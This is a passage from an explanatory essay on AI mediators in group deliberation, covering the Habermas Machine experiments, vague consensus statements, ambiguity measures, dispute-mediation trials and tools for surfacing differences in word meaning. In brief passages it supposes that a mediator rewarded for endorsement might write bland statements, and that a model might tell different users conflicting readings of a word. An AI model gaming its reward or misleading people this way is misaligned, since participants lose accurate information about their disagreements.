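In the main experiments, which had no human mediators, another 1,692 people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like whatever they read last, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 participants, in which the machine ignored the critiques when it wrote some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the revised statements that used the critiques above those that ignored them.

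The researchers also asked people before and after the discussions how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group in which 80 per cent agree and 20 per cent disagree scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When 372 other people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not rise.

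This convergence may not be due to the AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found a similar change in rounds where participants had preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's. Private mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is a person or a program.

The final test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions:

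| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Do more to encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was stronger for the first two than for the other three. Views on rejoining the European Union did not change. The researchers looked for signs that bias in the machine had caused these shifts and found none.

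As with deliberative polls, these percentages can't show whether people changed their minds or only changed how they understood a phrase such as "national pride".

### A statement about fair wages

Suppose that five people use the machine to discuss the minimum wage. Maya and Joe think a fair wage is one that covers rent and food, and they want £15 an hour. Graham and Ruth think a fair wage is what a small employer can afford to pay for the work, and they want to keep the present rate. Karim has not decided. The machine drafts three candidates and correctly predicts how everyone would rank them:

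| Candidate | Maya and Joe | Karim | Graham and Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The minimum wage should rise to £15." | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| "Every worker should get a fair wage." | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| "The minimum wage should stay as it is." | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

The statement about fair wages beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins. If asked to rate it, all five may well say they agree. But Maya has agreed to a large rise and Graham to no rise. This is a verbal agreement in Koch's strong form, since each would reject what the other means. It also hides a conflict over policy, because Maya and Graham would want different minimum wages even if nobody used the word "fair".

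A better language model would not solve this problem. The machine's models come from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model. A newer model might predict the five rankings more accurately, but it would then choose the statement about fair wages more reliably.

Critiques offer some protection, because Graham could write "Fair to whom?" and the revised statement might then spell out the two views. But people who think the meaning is obvious have no reason to ask, and Marti and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their answers. Keeping participants apart also makes the difference harder to discover. In an ordinary meeting, Graham would probably mention his wage bill, but here Maya reads only the machine's statement.

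The machine could also end a definitional dispute by accident, by writing a statement that avoids the disputed word. Ana and Ben, who disagree over "exploitation", might both accept that most paid kidney donors would be poor and that most would gain. But that statement leaves out what they want the law to do, and any paraphrase that leaves this out would hide their value disagreement if they had one.

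### What people took the statements to mean

The statement about fair wages is invented, and the published experiments don't show whether such cases occurred. Tessler and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed with a statement, how good its argument was, which statement they preferred and whether their views had changed. Their article reports no question about what a statement meant or what it would require anyone to do.

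The panel's clarity ratings come closest to measuring whether readers agree on what a word means, but they only measure whether a statement seems clear to each reader. A reader who is certain that a fair wage is an affordable one will find "Every worker should get a fair wage" perfectly clear, even if other readers understand "fair" differently.

In two thirds of the rounds, participants said afterwards that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original written opinion. This suggests that they did more than tolerate the statements, but it does not show that group members had come to share a view, because Maya and Graham could both say this about a sentence they interpreted differently.

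The researchers also measured how critiques changed the statements. They used a program to place each opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes" on the question under discussion. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29 per cent, which matched the minority's average share of the group. The revised statements gave them 36 per cent, so critiques moved the statements towards the dissenters. But the line shows only how far a text leans towards "yes". Replacing "a fair wage" with "a wage that covers rent and food" might change a statement's position, but so might a revision that kept "a fair wage" and expressed stronger support for a pay rise.

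The article does not report how often people asked in their critiques what a word meant, or how often the revisions then defined it. The data are public, so other researchers could count both.

### Whether vague statements win more support

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument about vague words on the assembly's statements. They expected ambiguous wording to help people agree by postponing their disagreements until someone had to apply the text to a case.

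Their measure of ambiguity uses cases rather than definitions. Raters read a policy and a specific case, and say whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. For a policy on fair wages, the case might be a café that pays a student £9 an hour. The two answers give each rater a score between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (permitted), and *x* is the average across raters. The disagreement about the case is:

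*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

*d* is 1 if the raters split evenly, 0.36 if nine out of ten say the policy permits the case and the other says it prohibits it, and 0 if they all give the same clear answer. A policy's ambiguity is its average *d* over many cases. The method fits Cohnitz's view that we learn more from how people apply a word than from the definition they offer.

One drawback is that the score combines ambiguity and disagreement, which Chen and Zhang measured separately. *d* is 1 both when no rater can say whether the café's wage is fair and when confident raters split evenly. The formula can be separated into one part for ambiguity and one for disagreement, but Dong and colleagues used the total when they compared ambiguity with support.

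They also used language models to invent the cases for the assembly's statements and to simulate the raters. To check this approach, they had people apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real incidents, with 30 people judging each policy. The simulated raters' ranking of the policies by ambiguity correlated only moderately with the human ranking (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). They did not run a similar check for the assembly's statements.

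The results went against their expectation. In groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous winning statements, and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little, so ambiguity did not seem to win over opponents.

Dong and colleagues found much the same on Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements about public issues. They studied one discussion about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous statements did not reliably attract more support from both of the main opposing camps in any of the four discussions, and in the one about energy they tended to attract less.

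This is good evidence against the simple idea that vaguer statements are more popular. It's weaker evidence about the Habermas Machine, because the analysis of the assembly covers only statements that won. In the invented group, "The minimum wage should rise to £15" would have lost the simulated election, so the analysis couldn't have compared its ratings with the vaguer winner's. A vague statement may beat the precise alternatives within a divided group, even if vague winners are slightly less popular than precise winners across all groups. Researchers could test this by scoring all the candidates, including those the machine rejected.

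*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a field project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, offers some support for the original worry. It says that people with different views usually agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones, and that a process guided by agreement may therefore favour statements too general to be useful, for example as the basis of a peace agreement.

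The two findings are compatible because a statement can be bland without being ambiguous. Everyone may understand "Children should grow up in safety" the same way and still not know what to do next. The project judged statements by how many people agreed with them, not by how people interpreted them, and called for an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is.

### Agreement as a goal

Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its goal of agreement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine can succeed only by producing an agreement, which leaves no room for people to finish by recognising that their positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement but did not think every discussion had to end in one. Since participants write in private, they never have to defend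 their reasons to each other.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, similarly questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. An article in Communications of the ACM accepts the experiments' statistics but criticizes their picture of deliberation as too simple. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, sums up one of the critics' fears as "shallow consensus that ignores value conflicts".

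Tessler and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. They say a group statement can report several opinions, and people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it. For example, the machine could write "Some of us think a fair wage must cover the cost of living, and others think it is what an employer can afford." Participants also did not have to end up on the same side, and in the first main experiment more than 60 per cent of the groups were still not unanimous afterwards.

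Palomo Hernández therefore overstates what the design rules out, but the objection still matters. The machine selects the sentence about the two kinds of fair wage only if it predicts that people will rank it above the alternatives. Describing a disagreement accurately does not in itself improve a statement's result in the simulated election.

In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals that people may criticise, change or reject, and say that a mediator should not force opinions into a single perspective. They worry that a machine rewarded when people endorse its statements might write short, bland ones for much larger groups, although it did not in the small groups they tested. They also suggest that AI mediators could ask clarifying questions, or report where a group agrees and where it disagrees.

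The article defines common ground much as Miller does, as the propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation. This standard is stricter than the one the experiments applied. Maya and Graham do not meet it, because they have accepted the same words but not the same proposition.

Zaghouani proposes that every candidate statement include a "tension" line naming the value conflicts the group has not resolved. For the minimum wage, one such conflict might be over who should bear the cost when a job doesn't pay enough to live on. The proposal is a blueprint that has not been tested. It also covers only conflicts that the machine or a participant has detected, so a difference over what "fair" means could still be missed.

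Some groups may be better off leaving a word vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a shared but flexible phrase can hold together a fragile coalition of people with different views. Trade unions and small businesses, for example, might campaign together for "fair wages" while knowing that they disagree about the amount. A mediator who insisted on a definition could break up the alliance without clearing up any misunderstanding.

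The vagueness is riskier when someone has to carry out the decision. Dong and colleagues cite Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum, whose question left it unclear what a Yes vote would authorise. The proposal failed by about one percentage point. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether such a question is clear before a vote.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also warns that a model might interpret a word like "equality" differently for different users. If Maya and Graham each asked a mediator privately about the statement on wages, it could tell Maya that "fair" refers to the cost of living and tell Graham that it refers to what employers can afford. Each would become more confident in a reading that the other rejects.

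### Mediators in a dispute over a basketball jersey

Other researchers have tested AI mediators in disputes where the parties want a settlement instead of a shared statement. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses an invented quarrel about a basketball jersey. The buyer claims to have received the wrong jersey and wants a refund. The seller replies that the buyer misread the listing, and the two post negative reviews of each other.

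The 164 human participants played the seller, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. Some participants had no mediator, some had a human mediator without professional experience, and others had an AI mediator built from two versions of GPT-5. After each message, the smaller version rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and if the score was above seven, the larger version wrote a message. The instructions for human and AI mediators listed signs of misunderstanding as one reason to step in, along with hostility, deadlock, unreasonable demands and a request for help.

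| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences were not statistically significant. The AI did reduce the sellers' negative emotions, which another language model rated from the text. The average rating fell from 0.24 before the AI's messages to 0.18 afterwards, with no significant fall in the other two conditions. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, the disputes it mediated tended to end in more valuable deals, although the evidence was borderline when the researchers added the buyer's and seller's gains together.

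Hale and Gratch recorded how often mediators asked for clarification, and the AI generally asked more often. They did not check whether the answers cleared anything up or whether the buyer and seller understood each other.

A trade-off can also settle a dispute without clarifying it. The two sides can exchange a refund for a deleted review and never agree about what the listing meant. That may be enough if they never do business again. But the terms of the deal can also be vague. The scoring treated "partial refund" as a single outcome, worth half a full refund, so a buyer who expected 80 per cent back and a seller who meant 10 per cent would have counted as agreeing. The AI also suggested, for example, that both sides update their reviews "to reflect the resolution", which the buyer might take to mean adding a sentence while the seller expects a new review.

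*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had people compare interventions written by GPT with those of inexperienced human mediators. The participants judged GPT's more likely to lead to a resolution, better timed and better justified. Those judgments don't show whether either party better understood what the other meant.

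### Moderators that write no statements

Automated moderators can also run a discussion without trying to produce agreement. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform that Stanford University researchers built for online deliberative polls. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, usually in video groups of 8 to 15.

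The platform does the procedural work of a human moderator. Participants join a queue to speak, and each turn lasts 45 seconds by default. If a participant has said nothing for about three minutes, the platform may prompt them to speak, sometimes by mentioning an argument from the briefing materials that the group has hardly discussed. Participants vote on when to move to the next topic. The platform does not rephrase what people say, summarise the discussion or look for consensus.

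Because the moderator writes no statements, it can't hide a disagreement behind the word "fair", but participants have to notice differences in meaning themselves. They can interrupt a speaker for 15 seconds, which some have done to ask for urgent clarification. They can also join the queue to ask what somebody meant, or put the question to the experts later.

In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues describe, organisers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, and a trial in Nepal produced broadly similar results. This suggests that the platform can replace a human moderator without changing where people's opinions end up. But the trials do not show whether people understood each other equally well, because a human moderator who asks what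 a word means could improve understanding without changing the average opinion.

The platform uses AI to combine the questions that different groups want to ask the experts. An organiser can use some of the original questions or have a language model write new ones for clusters of similar questions. Rewriting could create a small agreement in wording only. If one group asks whether a health scheme is fair to patients and another asks whether it is fair to taxpayers, a combined question about whether the scheme is "fair" might get an answer that helps only one group.

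*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because the Habermas Machine and similar systems still require participants to read, write and return as a discussion develops. Delegating this work would save participants time, but it would also make misunderstandings harder to catch. Maya can object to a statement about fair wages if she reads it and sees that Graham could take it another way. Her representative could do this only if it had her definition of "fair", which she may never have given it.

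## How a tool could raise a difference of meaning, and what its mistakes cost

Maya's AI representative can't object to a statement about fair wages if Maya has never told it what she means by "fair". A tool could simply ask her for a definition, but people often have none ready, or give one that they don't follow themselves. A longer procedure would rely less on definitions. Its parts already exist in the work of philosophers and computer scientists:

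1. Pick a word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Ask each person separately whether the word applies to several borderline cases, and what should happen in each.
3. Restate the dispute without the word.
4. Ask whether the parties still disagree about anything.
5. Show them the diagnosis and let them confirm, correct or reject it.

No experiment appears to have run all five steps together on a moral dispute, and the evidence for the separate steps is uneven.

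### Which steps have evidence behind them

Choosing which word to ask about is a weak point for such a tool. When Liu and colleagues made GPT-5.4 choose ambiguous expressions first, it found far fewer hidden disagreements than when it could ask about anything. Choosing should be easier in an open dispute, where people keep repeating the word, but the tool should still treat its choice as a guess and let participants suggest another word.

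There is better evidence for asking people separately. Liu and colleagues studied 18 real meetings. Of the IoA-Prober-8B questions that had divided participants, they accepted 94.5 per cent as revealing a genuine hidden disagreement, though a question counted as accepted if only one person approved it. The participants were colleagues with a shared task, so the figure may be lower among people who distrust each other.

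A forecasting study gives another reason to compare people's answers instead of letting a model guess where they differ. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the forecast. The researchers asked models to name the cruxes in advance, then had them make many forecasts and compared these in pairs. Before a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that free throws would matter, but one thing its forecasts differed over was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have, even when the models had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts.

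These were differences between one model's own answers, so the result may not apply to models that read an argument between people. But a model that can't predict where its own answers will diverge is unlikely to reliably predict where Ana's and Ben's will. Reber and colleagues also found that two forecasts with the same conclusion could take opposite sides on a crux, so a tool should also question people who seem to agree.

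The restatement in steps three and four is Chalmers's method of elimination, which is supported by philosophical argument and examples. Language models can rephrase a sentence easily, but no experiment described here tests whether their paraphrases preserve what each party cares about. Several systems ask people to confirm the result, as in step five. Approval shows that people recognise the description, but a test on disputes whose causes are known would give stronger evidence.

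### Running the procedure on the kidney payments

Suppose a tool runs the procedure on Ana and Ben in the version of their dispute where they disagree about the law. It picks "exploitation" and gives each of them four cases without showing them the other's answers:

| Case | Is it exploitation? | Should the law forbid such deals? |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaner sells a kidney to pay off debts and ends up better off | Ana yes, Ben no | Ana yes, Ben no |
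| A cleaner sells a kidney to pay off debts, falls ill and ends up worse off | Both yes | Both yes |
| A cleaner takes a dangerous, well-paid job to pay off debts and ends up better off | Ana yes, Ben no | Both no |
| A lawyer sells a kidney to buy a sports car | Both no | Both no |

Ana and Ben disagree about the word in the case of the dangerous job but agree about the law, so that case isolates their difference in meaning. If the tool had asked only about that case, it would have concluded that they differed only in meaning. The case of the cleaner who sells a kidney and ends up better off shows that they also disagree about something else.

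The tool then drafts a question without the word "exploitation": "Should the law stop poor people from selling a kidney if the sale would leave them better off?" Ana answers yes and Ben answers no. The tool's proposed diagnosis is that they use "exploitation" differently and also disagree about whether to allow these sales.

Ana might accept this, or she might object that the question doesn't mention that the cleaner has no other way to pay. The tool could then ask whether the state should help people clear such debts. Ben, who doesn't want the law to take away a poor person's best option, might support that. Ana's correction would have led them to a proposal that was in neither of their original positions.

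### Tools that ask people to clarify their values

Researchers have built several tools that do part of this work. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that lets one person argue with a language model about a subject such as abortion, immigration or war. It is meant for disputes so heated that people avoid them, and it does not aim to move anyone towards the middle. Its designers follow the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought that even a wholly mistaken opponent helps people understand their own beliefs.

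The user narrows the topic to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. The user then answers a model's questions about what they believe, why, and how strongly, and confirms or amends its summary of their answers. A second model uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent with its own core values and commitments. The tool fixes this profile before the argument starts so that the opponent does not drift towards the user's wording. A third model argues from the profile and tries to locate the disagreement, for instance by separating disputes about cause and effect from conflicts of values. Afterwards, the user gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed and differed.

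The published account mentions no check for differences in meaning. Designers could add one to the stage that separates facts from values, but a more basic limitation is that the tool generates the opponent. If Ana used CONSIDER, she would see a model's prediction of how someone like Ben might use "exploitation", and the real Ben may use it differently. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool clarifies users' values. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026, and their discussion raised the risks that users may come to prefer arguing with a machine, treat the exchange as a contest to win, or leave it more entrenched.

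*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes the moral graph as a record of people's values that developers could use to train language models. It defines a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and that matter to them for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects a value in this sense.

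GPT-4 interviewed each participant and turned the answers into a "values card", which the participant could edit. The cards show how one word can have different meanings. A person who values "honesty" may try to match every claim to the strength of the evidence, to speak so carefully that nobody misunderstands, or to say only what feels true to themselves. Two people who value honesty can compare their cards to see whether they mean the same thing. This resembles the second step of the procedure, except that the interview starts from a person's own choices instead of invented cases.

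Klingefjord and colleagues then looked for values that could be reconciled. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow to the graph from the old value to the new one. The participants were 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered how a chatbot should answer one of three questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and the process produced 85 values and 100 arrows.

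Ninety-seven per cent of participants arrived at a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". About 89 per cent felt well represented, and as many thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. People evidently found the process tolerable, which is an achievement with subjects like abortion, but these satisfaction ratings don't show whether a participant's card would mean the same thing to somebody else.

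Klingefjord and colleagues also say that conflicts between values are "often illusory", because one side has offered a slogan instead of a value or the two sides have different situations in mind. About 4 per cent of the time, they could not resolve a conflict and left it out of the graph. Participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk to a worried girl, so this figure does not show how many moral conflicts are real. An opponent and a supporter of legal abortion might agree that the chatbot should help her find a wise older person to confide in, and still vote for opposite laws. Replacing "Abortion is murder" with a value about giving advice changes the question and leaves the conflict over the law unresolved. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are about who wins and who loses, and that their process does not resolve them.

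*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares interpretations of a text from up to three of six worldviews, such as libertarian, communist and religious-conservative. A language model sorts the differences into conflicts of values, differences in definition, gaps in assumptions and differences in priority. For example, it could trace a dispute about universal basic income to the word "freedom", which the system's libertarian profile defines as the absence of coercion and its social-democratic profile as the capability to flourish.

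Those definitions come from profiles that the designers wrote, so the system may be finding differences that the designers put there. The 52 people in the main evaluation rated how well they could understand the analysis of differences at 4.07 out of 5 on average, but Stieger and colleagues left evaluating its correctness for future work. The profiles are also open to dispute. When three philosophy students rated how much each of 16 political dimensions mattered to each worldview, their ratings differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale in 39 per cent of cases. TruthSplit could suggest words and definitions for a mediator to ask about, but it can't diagnose a dispute between people it has not questioned.

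### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose nurses say the staffing on a ward is unsafe, and managers say it is safe because it meets the legal minimum. A tool tells them that they define "safe" differently. This is true, but the nurses want two more people on the night shift, and the managers don't want to pay for them. If the tool presents the difference in meaning as the whole dispute, the managers have a reason to end the discussion, and the nurses lose their chance to argue for more staff. Most of the harm falls on the nurses, because the current staffing continues. Calling a value conflict "just semantics" will often hurt whichever side wants something to change.

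Missing a definitional dispute does different damage. Suppose parents at a school spend an evening arguing about whether to "ban" phones. Half think a ban means leaving phones at home, and oppose it because their children travel alone. The others only want pupils to put phones in lockers during lessons, which everyone would accept. If nobody notices that they mean different things, they waste the evening. And if they go on to sign rival petitions and call each other reckless, they may not be willing to drop the quarrel when somebody finally asks what "ban" means.

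A tool that classifies most disputes of each kind correctly can still be wrong in half of its flags. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 disputes are definitional and 800 are not, and that the tool classifies 80 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 160 of the definitional disputes and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 160 of the other 800, so half of its 320 flags are mistaken.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The tool is right about 800 of the 1,000 disputes, but a tool that never flagged anything would also be right about 800, so a developer who reports only that a tool is "80 per cent accurate" has not shown that it is useful.

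If only 50 of the 1,000 disputes are definitional, the same tool flags 40 of them correctly and 190 other disputes wrongly, so about five out of six flags are wrong. Nobody has measured the true share of disputes that are definitional, and it probably varies with the subject and the people involved.

Whether such a tool does more good than harm depends on what it does with a flag. Suppose that catching a definitional dispute saves 20 minutes of discussion. A needless question about a word costs 5 minutes, while wrongly telling people that they are only arguing about a word does as much harm as losing 80 minutes. Minutes are a crude measure of a dismissed grievance, and all these figures are assumed, but they show how the two uses differ:

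| Definitional disputes per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Net effect of asking a question | Net effect of announcing a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 2,400 minutes saved | 9,600 minutes lost |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 150 minutes lost | 14,400 minutes lost |

In general, if a correct flag brings a benefit *b* and a wrong one has a cost *c*, acting on a flag is worthwhile when the chance that it is correct is greater than

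*c* / (*b* + *c*)

The share of flags that must be correct is 20 per cent (5/25) for a question and 80 per cent (80/100) for a verdict. With 200 definitional disputes in 1,000, a tool that catches 160 of them could reach 80 per cent only by cutting its wrong flags from 160 to 40. It would then have to classify 95 per cent of the other 800 disputes correctly.

Letting participants reject a diagnosis could help. If they rejected three quarters of the wrong flags and a tenth of the correct ones, 144 correct and 40 wrong flags would remain, so 78 per cent would be correct. That is a large improvement, but under these assumptions it is still too low to treat a flag as a verdict. The improvement also depends on people being willing to contradict the tool. The managers on the ward have little reason to reject a diagnosis that suits them, so one side's objection should be enough to overturn it.

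The calculation assumes that every dispute is either definitional or not, but Ana and Ben disagree about both a word and the law. A tool that reports both disagreements is less likely to do harm than one that has to choose between them. A wrong diagnosis can also lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Chen and Zhang point out that deliberation takes a lot of resources, often because everyone has to take part at once, and that it can fail when people lack the context they need to judge a case.

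### The power to choose neutral words

The wording of the sentence that replaces the disputed word can also favour one side. "Should the law let people accept compensation for donating a kidney?" and "Should the law let people sell their kidneys?" describe the same proposal, but Ben would probably prefer the first and Ana the second. Even "Most paid donors will be worse off in five years than if they had kept the kidney", which avoids "exploitation", calls people who are paid "donors". It also makes their later welfare the issue, which leaves out any objection to putting a price on body parts.

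A tool that starts with facts and leaves the law until last may also lead people to think the facts should settle the matter. If the same model writes the borderline cases for every group, it may keep presenting the same narrow range of concerns. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that the opponents CONSIDER generates could look diverse while drawing on only a few moral outlooks.

They also warn of "belief offloading", in which people rely partly on a system to form their moral beliefs. Users who repeatedly read a model's summaries of their views might start to adopt its vocabulary. Asking users to confirm each summary protects them only partly, because people can sincerely approve a sentence they would never have written. The stories behind the moral graph carry a similar risk. GPT-4 wrote each story to make a change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether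 it was. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people.

The effects of such exchanges may last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They had eight rounds of interaction in a session of about 55 minutes and rated the same acts again two weeks later. If a tool presented as only clarifying people's words also changed how they judged an act, it would influence them in a way nobody had agreed to.

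No wording is neutral to everyone, but a tool can make its wording easier to challenge. It could ask each side to write its own version of the disputed question, then show both versions to both sides. If Ana and Ben each answer both versions the same way, the wording probably isn't affecting their answers. If their answers change, they have found another word to discuss. The tool should also let people return to the original word if they need it.

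### When to interrupt

A tool also has to decide when to intervene. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) compared human and language-model judgments on this question. They cut online and spoken discussions into excerpts of six comments, then asked ten experts in computational social science and six open language models whether a facilitator should step in, either to encourage something good or to discourage something bad.

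Most of the experts chose to leave most discussions alone. The models chose to intervene much more often, usually to offer encouragement. In 36 cases, no expert made the same choice as most of the models. In the five cases where the models were most united in differing from the experts, people were telling stories and sharing impressions, not quarrelling. Tsirmpas and colleagues suggest that the experts considered this talk neutral and in no need of help, while the models treated it as an opportunity for praise.

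A tool with this habit would interrupt people over words that were causing no trouble. It would do so often enough to be annoying, because people use vague words constantly and usually understand each other well enough. The interruptions would also wear out the group's patience, so participants might dismiss the one question that mattered.

The evidence is limited to older open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the study was about encouragement and discouragement, not requests for clarification. When Tsirmpas and colleagues asked the models to predict whether a real facilitator would speak next, some erred by predicting it almost every time and others by hardly ever predicting it. A smaller program the researchers trained for this task was more consistent. Its users can also set how confident it must be before it recommends stepping in, so they could require more confidence for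 a diagnosis than for a question.

The study uses human judgment as its standard because researchers have no reliable way to measure whether an intervention improves a discussion. The experts' caution may be wise, or they may be missing chances to help. Finding out would require an experiment that varied how often a tool interrupted and then measured how well people understood each other.

### Consent and equal access

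Liu and colleagues propose three safeguards for tools that look for hidden disagreements. Everyone should know beforehand that a model will guess at their unstated assumptions, and consent to it. All participants, not just the organiser, should see the questions and combined results. When people split over a question, the group should treat the split as a reason to talk, not as a finding about anyone.

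They also advise against three uses. They say employers and platforms should not analyse a conversation without the participants' knowledge. They say nobody should use the results to decide on hiring, pay or performance, because the model's descriptions of people's private aims are guesses. They also oppose writing questions designed to create a division that wasn't there. Liu and colleagues plan to release their model under a licence that forbids surveillance, but they accept that a licence can't prevent every misuse. In their study, participants kept the transcripts, and the researchers received only the questions and anonymous judgments of those questions.

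These safeguards suit a team whose members want to understand each other and have equal access to the tool. Public disputes are often less equal. A council that runs the tool at a consultation about its own housing plan chooses the model, the cases and the wording, and it may benefit if the tool labels residents' objections "definitional". Consent means little if people who refuse lose their say in the plan. An independent organiser could run the tool, or residents could choose some of the cases.

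Making results visible also conflicts with keeping answers private. In a group of two, the combined results reveal what the other person said, and in a group of five, a lone dissenter may be easy to identify. People should know this before they answer. A tool also should not collect answers one by one and report a difference to only one party, since that party would gain an advantage in the argument.

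Tsirmpas and colleagues recommend human oversight and telling participants when a model is involved. A human moderator could review each proposed question before the group sees it, which would reduce needless interruptions. But the moderator might start to trust the tool too much, or filter out questions that are awkward for the organiser.

### Why it may still be worth asking

A mediator who says nothing also affects the outcome. If the parents at the school keep arguing about a "ban", the mediator's silence helps those who want the meeting to end without a decision. Human moderators also choose words, misjudge disputes and have favourites, and few of them leave a record that others can check. Researchers can publish a tool's instructions and test them on thousands of invented disputes before anyone relies on the tool.

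The procedure also makes a false alarm less harmful than a wrong verdict would be. Suppose the tool flags a possible dispute only over the word "safe" between the nurses and managers, and asks what each would do about the night shift. The nurses say the ward needs two more people, and the managers say it doesn't. The flag was wrong, but the answers have revealed the real conflict, and the nurses' demand is still under consideration. The two sides have lost a few minutes and can now argue about staffing.

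It makes sense to start using the tool where a mistake would do little harm and the participants want help. A group could call on it when an argument is going in circles, or use it once before a vote to check that everybody understands the motion the same way.
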